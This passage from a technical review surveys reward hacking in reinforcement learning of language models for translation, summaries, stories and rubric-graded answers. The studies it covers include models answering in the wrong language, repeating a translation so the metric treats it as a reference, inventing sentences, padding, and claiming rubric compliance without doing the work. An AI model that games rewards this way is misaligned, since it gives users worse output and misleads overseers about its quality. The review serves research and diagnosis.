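Without the penalty, all three rewards raised COMET and lowered BLEURT. When He and colleagues read the outputs from the COMET-QE-DA run, they found many in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET did not detect the problem because it resembles the QE model used as the reward, an instance of metric interference. COMET fell for Ukrainian–English and Ukrainian–Czech, but the average still rose because the Czech–Ukrainian score increased from 57.3 to 73.8. BLEURT for Czech–Ukrainian fell from 43.4 to 30.1.

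The drop in the overlap metric reflected a real loss of translation quality in this run. For Ukrainian–English, chrF fell from 45.3 to 10.2, far more than paraphrasing would normally cause. A translation in the wrong language is useless to the person who asked for it, and the whisky example shows that the QE model can overrate such a translation. This run was therefore reward hacking, even though nobody collected human ratings of it.

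In the final results, BLEURT was above the starting model's score in eight of the 12 settings, so most of the other unpenalised runs look harmless. These results can hide a late decline, because He and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint on separate development data. In three of the four settings with COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT declined at some point while the reward rose. In two of those three, BLEURT had risen first, so a good earlier checkpoint was available.

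### What the penalty fixed and what it missed

The penalty targets the two errors that He and colleagues saw most often. With $|x|$ and $|y|$ for the lengths of the source and the translation, the new reward is

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x|\notin[L,U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They made $P$ infinite, so a translation that fails either test ranks below any that passes both. The limits $L$ and $U$ cover the most common 50% of length ratios in the supervised training data. This is strict, since it apparently rules out about half of the translations in that data.

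The penalty improved the final BLEURT score in 10 of the 12 settings, and 11 of the penalised models beat their starting model. In one setting the reward fell during training while BLEURT rose, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was failing.

Professional translators then compared English-Chinese translations, in both directions, from the penalised Llama-2 model and its starting model. They judged the penalised model's translations at least as good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Training therefore seldom made a translation worse, but because the figures include ties, it is unclear how often it made one better. The translators did not assess a model trained without the penalty, so the evidence for the penalty's effect comes from automatic scores.

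A hallucination of normal length in the right language passes both tests and so avoids the penalty. Language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little data. When NLLB-200 was trained on the languages with more data, with UniTE-MUP as the reward, BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 60.5 despite the penalty. He and colleagues suspect that other kinds of errors caused the drop. They also tried minimum risk training, which learns from all the sampled translations instead of only the best one. It had the same problem without the penalty and was hard to stabilise even with it.

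### A reward model that was right 99.5% of the time

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that their model invented content when translating Chinese video subtitles into English. A length check would probably have missed this, because the translations showed no unusual change in length. GPT-4o wrote a strong translation of each passage, the starting model (Qwen2.5-7B-Chat) wrote a weak one, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model learned to prefer the strong one, choosing it 99.5% of the time.

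This test is easier than it sounds, because the reward model only had to distinguish GPT-4o's writing from that of one much smaller model, and any consistent difference between them would be enough. GPT-4o's translations were also more complete, averaging 4.00 out of 4 against 3.40 for the starting model. The reward model may have learned to give higher scores to fuller text, whether or not the extra material was in the source, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

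Li and colleagues trained the translator with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward rose throughout, but the resulting model was worse than one given ordinary supervised training on the same passages, and some high-scoring translations contained sentences with no counterpart in the source. They also tracked the difference in score between the strong translations and the model's own. They interpret the reward model's scores as showing steady progress, but by GPT-4o's ratings the difference first shrank and then grew, which probably means the translations improved and then got worse.

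Their remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on what the translator now writes. If $\pi$ is the translator and $r$ the reward model, the two pursue opposite goals:

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{strong}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

In each round, the current translator produces new weak translations, and the reward model learns to score them below the strong ones. The translator then trains against the reward model, which stays fixed. If the translator has learned to invent sentences, the next round's weak translations will contain them, and the reward model can learn to penalize them. Each round also includes some of the translator's older outputs, so that the reward model continues to penalize earlier faults.

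The table shows three rounds. The first uses a reward model trained only on the starting model's translations, as in the pilot. CometKiwi did not supply the reward. The last four columns come from a separate English–Chinese experiment on standard test data, in which one version of the reward model was also trained to predict BLEU.

| | Subtitles: GPT-4o rating (1–4) | Subtitles: CometKiwi | No BLEU term: BLEU | No BLEU term: CometKiwi | BLEU term: BLEU | BLEU term: CometKiwi |
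|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Retraining the reward model clearly helped in the second round. In the third, GPT-4o's rating of the subtitles fell while the CometKiwi score still rose, so alternating the training did not completely remove the problem.

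The first round's rating of 3.26 is below the supervised model's 3.46 but above the starting model's 3.13. The invented sentences are a recognisable exploit, but the translations as a whole may have been slightly better than before training. This would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires quality to fall below the starting model's.

In the English–Chinese experiment without the BLEU term, BLEU fell from round to round and ended below its starting value while CometKiwi kept rising. The version with the BLEU term finished higher on both metrics, so a higher CometKiwi score did not require a lower BLEU score. No human raters compared the two versions, and it is unclear from the scores alone whether the lower BLEU reflected paraphrasing or worse translations.

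The subtitle ratings also have a weakness, because GPT-4o supplied both the model translations and the ratings. Li and colleagues also asked three volunteers to rate subtitle translations, and the volunteers' average scores were close to GPT-4o's.

### MetricX as the only reward

*Mending the Holes* gives the most detailed account of how a strong QE model can fail as a reward. The paper uses MetricX without reference texts and reverses its sign, so scores run from −25 to 0 and higher is better. In one test, which asked for a Chinese translation of an English sentence, an English paraphrase of the sentence scored −0.66, close to perfect.

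A very small model, with half a billion parameters, learned a stranger exploit in which it wrote a translation, added a label and then repeated the translation. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference text, and when there is a reference, it follows the translation in the input. MetricX therefore probably processed the second copy as a reference that matched the translation exactly. In preliminary experiments, the small model did this in 100% of its outputs, but the paper's eight-billion-parameter models never did.

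The larger models failed more simply, by translating into the wrong language. This happened in 92.43% of translations from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca when it trained with MetricX as its only reward. The fix gives any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible score, −25, and adds a word-alignment term to the reward. To compute this term, a multilingual language model matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If $m$ source words and $n$ translated words yield $k$ matched pairs, precision is $k/n$ and recall is $k/m$, so padding lowers precision and omissions lower recall. The F1 score of precision and recall, multiplied by 20, is added to the MetricX score.

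The alignment term created a new weakness, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The reward therefore needs a detector that removes passages in another language before word matching.

The next table shows the effect of each part. The metric scores are averages for translations from the paper's main test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in all languages into word pieces in the same way. xCOMET is a learned metric, which here gives the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language.

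| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX alone | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65.2 |

Training on MetricX alone led to reward hacking. The rule about wrong languages matters for measuring reward hacking because, without the rule, xCOMET scored a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100 when the request was for Chinese.

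Without human ratings of the version in the third row, it is unclear whether its translations were worse than the starting model's. With the language check in place, xCOMET rose by five points and spBLEU fell by three. The paper attributes the fall to padding. Several of its examples show that the MetricX reward does score padded translations too highly, and this version's translations average 79.1 tokens, well above the references' 62.0. But the starting model wrote even longer translations and had a higher spBLEU, so length alone does not explain the fall.

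The weight on word alignment poses a similar problem. On validation data, raising it from 0 to 5 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32 and xCOMET slightly. Raising it further, from 5 to 20, added 1.4 points of spBLEU but lowered xCOMET by 1.5 points. The paper chose 20 because training on one neural metric can inflate others, while spBLEU follows a fixed rule. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that people would prefer the result, because the human raters who favoured the repaired model compared it only with the starting model.

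### When one reward drowns out another

A language failure can also start with a reward that doesn't use QE. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) asked models for translations that were accurate and easy to read. They used the sum of BLEURT and an automatic readability score as the reward.

GRPO adds the rewards together before it standardises them, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. Suppose two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The quantity that GRPO trains on then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. Ichihara and colleagues instead standardise each reward within the group and then add the results:

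$$A_g=\sum_{i}\frac{R_i(q,o_g)-\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)}$$

Here $R_i(q,o_g)$ is the score that reward $i$ gives to output $o_g$ for the prompt $q$. Both correlations become 0.71, whatever the original scales.

The change made a large difference for English–Chinese translation with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the reward, compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's.

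| | Outputs not in Chinese | BLEURT | Preferred to starting model by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 0.69 | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| Rewards standardised separately | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| GRPO, with a language penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |
| Rewards standardised separately, with a language penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | 74.0% |

The model exploited the readability score. Ordinary GRPO with a penalty for outputs in another language did nearly as well as the new method. Standardising each reward separately doesn't require anyone to anticipate the exploit, but it gives every reward equal weight, which a team may not want.

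The Japanese results show that a drop in BLEURT is hard to interpret by itself. GRPO training lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60 for the Llama model and from 0.66 to 0.62 for Sarashina, a Japanese model. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model with its starting model, it preferred the trained Llama model in 35.6% of comparisons and the trained Sarashina model in 66.0%. Llama had begun to answer in English, and one such answer scored 0.99 for readability. Sarashina's readability also rose sharply. The prompt asked for easily readable Japanese, so the model's lower BLEURT may partly reflect simpler wording. Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings, so the Sarashina result depends on the judgment of one language model.

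### Five rewards for the same translator

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained copies of one seven-billion-parameter model on five different rewards. Two were the existing metrics BLEURT and CometKiwi. They trained the other three on translations between Chinese and English, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- a Bradley–Terry reward model, which gives each translation a score without explanation
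- a pointwise judge, which reasons about one translation at a time and then scores it
- GRRM, which reads all the translations in a group together, compares them in writing, and then ranks and scores them.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the results on a 100-point scale with access to reference texts.

| Reward | Judge score, Chinese–English | Judge score, English–Chinese | Judge score, English into seven other languages | BLEURT, English into seven other languages |
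|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 | 57.14 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 | 66.55 |
| CometKiwi | 88.78 | 84.50 | 75.40 | 61.44 |
| Bradley–Terry | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 | 56.53 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 | 27.53 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 | 64.65 |

All five rewards improved translation into English. With the pointwise judge, translation in the other directions collapsed because the model started writing English regardless of the target language. Testing only Chinese–English would have shown a gain of 3.5 points and missed this failure.

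Judging translations one at a time also produces many tied scores, which weaken GRPO's training signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it scored them separately, and to 22–40% when it scored them in groups. During training, the pointwise judge's rewards quickly rose to near their ceiling, after which they barely differed between good and bad translations.

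When the request is for German, GRRM can compare an English answer with a German one, which probably makes the wrong language easier to spot. The comparison would help less if all the answers were in English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that GRRM may give a high score to the best translation in a group even when the whole group is poor.

They also describe severe reward hacking and catastrophic results with the Bradley–Terry reward, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the pointwise judge. The scores for translation from English barely differ from the starting model's. The only clear fall, from 74.30 to 66.91, is on a harder English–Chinese test of idioms, slang and specialist terms. The model tended to answer in English when it shouldn't have, so some exploitation of the reward is likely, but this exploitation caused no general collapse.

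### Which runs were reward hacking

The table sets out the evidence for the disputed runs. "Independent evidence" means measures that did not supply the reward.

| Run | Reward | Independent evidence | Human ratings | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, NLLB-200, little data | COMET-QE-DA | BLEURT 59.4 → 41.4; many outputs in the wrong language | None of this run | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, first round | Learned preference for GPT-4o's translations | GPT-4o rating 3.13 → 3.26; some invented sentences | Volunteers' scores close to GPT-4o's | In some outputs; not shown for the whole run |
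| *Mending the Holes*, MetricX alone | MetricX | spBLEU 15.73 → 1.47; 92% in the wrong language | None of this run | Yes |
| *Mending the Holes*, with language check | MetricX and language check | spBLEU 15.73 → 12.38; xCOMET 65.73 → 70.84 | None of this run | Unclear |
| Ichihara and colleagues, Llama, Chinese | BLEURT and readability | 69% not in Chinese; judge prefers it in 33% of cases | None | Yes, of the readability score |
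| Ichihara and colleagues, Sarashina, Japanese | BLEURT and readability | Judge prefers it in 66% of cases | None | Not shown |
| Yang and colleagues, pointwise judge | Pointwise judge | Judge score 65.71 → 8.15 outside Chinese; answers in English | None | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry model | Judge score 65.71 → 64.93 outside Chinese; some answers in English | None | Likely on the harder test |

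The clear cases of reward hacking all involve output in the wrong language, which a program can usually detect and a reader can quickly confirm. Padding and invented content are harder to count, and the missing human ratings matter most for these.

### How WMT treats systems tuned on metrics

WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs competitions that supply many of the test sets in these experiments. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic rankings might favour systems that choose their outputs by QE or minimum Bayes risk decoding, because these systems use similar metrics. They said that the official ranking would be based on human evaluation and would replace the automatic one.

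The 2025 warning covers methods that use a metric to choose among finished translations and doesn't mention models trained on a metric. The same concern applies to those models, since the COMET score of He and colleagues' NLLB-200 model rose while it was writing in the wrong language. Kocmi and colleagues published the preliminary rankings to help entrants write up their systems, so an entrant that trained on a QE reward should not cite its rank there as evidence that people prefer its translations.

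## Summaries, stories and long answers scored by LLM judges

BLEU and ROUGE are almost useless for judging which of two short stories is better. Unlike a translation, a story has no source to check it against, and two good stories for the same prompt may share little beyond the characters' names. Long answers to health or science questions have the same problem to a lesser degree, because good answers can select and order the facts in many ways. A team that trains on a judge's score must therefore compare that score with other evidence, such as a stronger judge's scores, comparisons with the starting model, counts of particular phrases or readers' opinions.

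Most of these rewards are weighted rubric scores. With $s_k=1$ if the judge finds criterion $k$ met, $s_k=0$ if not, and $w_k$ for the criterion's weight, the reward, in the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a science question has three criteria worth 10, 9 and 4 points. An answer that meets the first two scores 19/23, or 0.83. It gets the same score if it also contains several false statements that no criterion covers. A high score can therefore be misleading even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

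### A full score for one sentence

*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write artificial abstracts of biology papers. The aim was to share the general character of a text collection without exposing the texts. Each prompt listed eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. Another language model read the abstract and inferred its attributes, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt.

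Reinforcement learning raised this share, but the model began to write single sentences. One output about memory and synaptic plasticity in fruit flies matched all eight attributes in 16 words, while the real abstracts average about 300 tokens. None of the attributes required the output to be an abstract, and some were easy to match in one sentence. For example, one required only that the text mention no specific disease.

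Hu and colleagues noticed the problem when MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones, fell sharply during training. The generated texts were meant to resemble real abstracts, so the fall was a loss of quality. The reward also overrated an identifiable feature, the one-sentence format, so this was reward hacking. MAUVE would be a doubtful measure of quality for stories, since a better story need not resemble the average one.

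The model could have met the criteria without writing so little. When Hu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with supervised training on the earlier model's best abstracts, the new model matched about as many attributes and MAUVE stayed high.

Rubrics more often encourage a model to write too much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward a text for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training on medical questions with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the share of the first kind that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

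Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal must come from the rubric. No human readers compared the answers, so the evidence that the trained model's answers were worse rests on the models' judgment.

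### Stories that improve on one criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories can improve on one criterion while getting worse overall. They trained several copies of Qwen3-4B, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. The copies kept improving on their own criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

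By contrast, an ordinary rubric reward, which scores each story on all the criteria at once, rose almost to its maximum while the trained model's win rate against the starting model levelled off at 55–65%, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table compares this model with one trained by Motwani and colleagues' own method.

| | Repetition score (lower is better) | Wins against starting model | Entropy, relative to starting model |
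|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | – | 1.00 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 13.58 | 57.5% | 0.73 |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | 7.52 | 73.9% | 0.93 |

Some stories from the ordinary run also contained non-English tokens in the middle of English sentences. Motwani and colleagues treat these tokens and the repetition as reward hacking. Both are clear faults, but GPT-5.2 still chose the trained model's stories slightly more often than the starting model's, so overall quality had probably not fallen. It is also unclear whether the tokens raised the reward or were a side effect of training. Scoring the same stories with the tokens removed would help settle this.

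Their method changes the reward in two ways. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares each story with the seven others that the model wrote for the same prompt, and the reward is the share of comparisons the story wins. Second, training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13, with half the weight always on the newest. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

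With pairwise rewards of this kind, every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always one half, whether the stories get better or worse. The usual reward curve therefore can't show whether the model is improving, and anyone using such a reward has to compare the model with its starting point separately.

Motwani and colleagues also derive a formula that helps to explain why quality stops rising. Take two stories for the same prompt whose quality differs by $|\Delta|$, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the better one. Letting the judge choose, instead of picking a story at random, raises expected quality by

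$$\text{Gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big].$$

If the stories differ in quality by 0.2, the judge's choice raises quality by 0.04 when the judge is right 70% of the time and lowers it by 0.02 when the judge is right 40% of the time. They prove that a small, idealised training step on the pairwise reward changes expected quality in proportion to this gain or loss. Quality can therefore level off because the stories have become too similar, because the judge can no longer tell which is better, or because its right and wrong choices cancel out. Quality falls under such a step only if the judge favours worse stories on balance. A team could distinguish these cases by having people rate pairs of stories from a late checkpoint and comparing their choices with the judge's.

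### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One model first received supervised training on answers from a larger model that was shown the rubric and told to maximise its score. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model increasingly wrote that its answers were correct, complete or in line with the rubric, without supplying the content.

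In one task, a model had to write a derivation in statistical physics. Its answer contained a description of the derivation instead of the derivation itself, along with claims that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to a second model's answer that contained actual formulas.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged such language in 3,082 of the first model's 4,096 answers, or 75.2%. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with a new prompt instructing it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then withdrew credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for the content.

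| Stage | Mean score for all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading with the new prompt | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

About 96% of the fall came from the regrading. Qwen3-32B could evidently recognise most of the empty claims once the prompt warned about them, so its original scores do not show the limit of its ability. But the new prompt also required quotations, and the experiment doesn't show whether the warning or this requirement mattered more.

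The new prompt may also be too strict with honest answers. The second model's small drop in mean score, from 0.894 to 0.889, doesn't rule this out, because only the 1.7% of its answers that the search had flagged were regraded. Those answers lost an average of roughly 0.3 points. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would show how much of the first model's fall came from the stricter prompt.

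The inflated scores also weakened GRPO's training signal by producing ties. In 41.2% of the first model's groups, all eight answers to a question received full marks.

Before reinforcement learning, the first model had learned to copy finished answers, while the second had learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on text that the second model wrote itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the finished answers contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. In another run, they asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. After reinforcement learning, many answers in that run were instead outlines that told the reader what to explain. A simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

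### Which weaknesses a model finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known flaws into a judge to see when a model would exploit them. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with each of the four features, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

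For each feature, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well than in those that did not.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
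| Health advice | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both tasks, the model exploited a feature sooner if it tended to accompany good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that early training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, making it more common. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how often the model used each feature at the start. The researchers think the features in the two remaining runs were too rare for the model to discover in time.

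Some exploits did more damage than others. On a health benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, the one that learned to use particular words scored 44.4, and the one that learned to use blessings scored 43.2. The last two lost much of the benefit of training but still scored slightly above the starting model, so their behavior would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

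Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first exploit before training began. Their judges compared answers to maths problems with the correct answer, and some judges accepted certain kinds of empty answer. For each kind, they measured how often the starting model wrote it, $\hat p$, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, the false-positive rate (FPR). With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is the exposure:

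$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Each step used 256 answers. An empty answer's exposure is the number of times per step that the model is expected to write it and the judge to accept it. If the model writes one kind of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, its exposure is 3.1. A second kind, which the model writes only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time, has an exposure of 0.7. Testing the judge alone would wrongly suggest that the second kind is the greater danger.

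A model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, and it was the kind the starting model wrote most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions in advance for six further runs, and all were correct. They blocked one kind of answer in four other runs and correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them.

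Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers, so a rewarded answer counts for more when most of the others in its group fail. In a group of eight with an acceptance rate of $q$, an accepted answer's standardised score is $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, for a score of 1.9, and about 64% of answers to easy ones, for a score of 0.7.

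A highly accurate judge can still be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited on hard problems with all three random seeds, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited with only one. The more accurate judge accepted some kinds of empty answer far more often.

These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. It almost never wrote the empty answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its supervised training. Exposure also did not predict later exploits. In several runs, the first kind of answer was overtaken by another that the judge accepted more often.

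Nobody has tested the formula on long answers, where rubric scores give partial credit. But it fits a result in *OPD Before RL*, where the same judge scored two models and only one learned to make empty claims. If supervised training had made that model more likely to write such claims, their exposure would have been higher from the start. Reading a few thousand of the starting model's outputs and checking how the judge scores the unusual ones could reveal a problem that testing the judge alone would miss.

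### Summaries written for a confident prediction

A judge's score can also come from a prediction. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise LinkedIn members' profiles and job searches. A larger language model read each summary and predicted whether the member had applied for a particular job.

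They tried two versions of the reward. The plain version gave 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The log-probability version also depended on confidence. With $y=1$ if the member applied and $y=0$ otherwise, it was

$$R=(2y-1)\big(\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})\big).$$

If the member did apply, raising the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.99 leaves the plain reward at 1 but raises the log-probability reward from 2.2 to 4.6. The log-probability version therefore keeps favouring summaries that make the prediction more certain. Its summaries focused on the member's recent activity at the expense of other information. One described the member as "highly relevant" to any job in three broad categories, which resembles the claims of compliance that Qwen3-32B rewarded.

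An LLM judge, whose scores human annotators checked, rated both sets of summaries.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Log-probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |

Arora and colleagues call the log-probability result reward hacking. The lower accuracy and conciseness support their view that these summaries were worse than the others, but coverage hardly differed. This may be because coverage measured the share of sources that a summary reflected, so a brief mention could count as much as a full account. The ratings don't include the starting model, so we can't tell from them whether training made its summaries worse.

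LinkedIn also tested the summaries by using them in a separate system that predicts members' behaviour. Summaries from the plain-reward model raised that system's ROC-AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.743 to 0.769. Arora and colleagues did not include the log-probability version in that comparison, so the practical effect of its narrower summaries is unknown.

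### Whether a second judge would notice

Many of these findings depend on a second judge, which may make the same mistakes as the first. *Rubric Dropout* measures reward hacking partly by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, while acknowledging that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". Suppose each judge's score is the true quality $Q$ plus an error $S$ that both share and an error of its own, $e_1$ or $e_2$. The gap is then

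$$(Q+S+e_1)-(Q+S+e_2)=e_1-e_2.$$

An error that both judges share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so a model can exploit it without widening the gap between the scores. A growing gap is good evidence that the judges are diverging, but both judges could still be wrong if the gap stays steady.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence that judges share weaknesses. It examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that all three frontier models rejected. In 36.0% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 34.6% the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point instead of the right one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A stronger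 judge of this kind would catch many of these errors but still be prone to the rest. The count excludes mistakes that any of the three frontier models also made, so the true number is probably higher.

In an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a second judge may have failed to detect real damage. Their self-praising model's score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for a model trained without the bonus. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the style the model had learned. The benchmarks test different abilities, so the contrast doesn't prove this.

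Judges from different companies can also disagree about how much a model has improved. Motwani and colleagues had three such judges compare stories from their trained models with stories from the starting model, and also score the stories against a rubric.

| Judge | Wins, ordinary rubric reward | Wins, Rubric Curriculum RL | Change in rubric score, Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% | +4.7 |
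| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% | +6.9 |

All three preferred the Rubric Curriculum RL stories to the starting model's, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave them a slightly lower rubric score, so its verdict depended on whether it compared stories or scored them one at a time. The human annotators' 70.5% preference supports the pairwise result. The annotators did not read stories from the ordinary rubric run, which showed a clear improvement according to GPT-5.2 and almost none according to Claude Opus 4.5.

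## How to test a disputed run

Some runs still show a rising reward without a rise in BLEU or ROUGE after the seed and significance checks described earlier. For such a run, the team has to find out whether the text is better than the starting model's, and whether the outputs have gained a feature that earns more reward than it should. The six steps below are roughly ordered by the time and money they take, starting with the least. The first two need only stored outputs and computing time, the next three take a few days of reading and editing, and the last requires paid raters.

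The steps start from the single set of held-out outputs per checkpoint recommended earlier. Before scoring these outputs, the team should write down which evaluators it will use and what would count as a fall in quality, because with enough metrics and checkpoints, someone can find support for either verdict.

### Step 1: Score every checkpoint with independent evaluators

An evaluator helps only if its errors differ from the reward's. The team should choose evaluators that share neither training data nor a base model with the reward. It should also avoid an LLM judge from the same family as the model being trained, because LLM judges tend to favour their own family's outputs, as Pombal and colleagues note.

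Newer and larger evaluators aren't always more accurate. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on translations from English into German. It identified the better translation 68% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual language model. From German into English, CometKiwi's accuracy was only 59%, while GPT-4o's was 71%. CometKiwi would therefore be a reasonable choice for English-to-German translations but a poor one for German-to-English.

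The safest way to choose an evaluator is to test the candidates on outputs from the disputed run. If people compare 200 pairs of outputs, including some from late checkpoints, the team can count how often each evaluator agrees with them. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an evaluator that agrees 70% of the time from chance, but not from one that agrees 65% of the time.

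Learned metrics can share a weakness even when none of them supplied the reward. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. For English–Icelandic, every other learned metric rose as the number of samples grew, while BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) fell for all but the largest model. The translations contained text in unrelated languages such as Chinese, so the falling BLEU and chrF++ scores reflected a real decline in quality.

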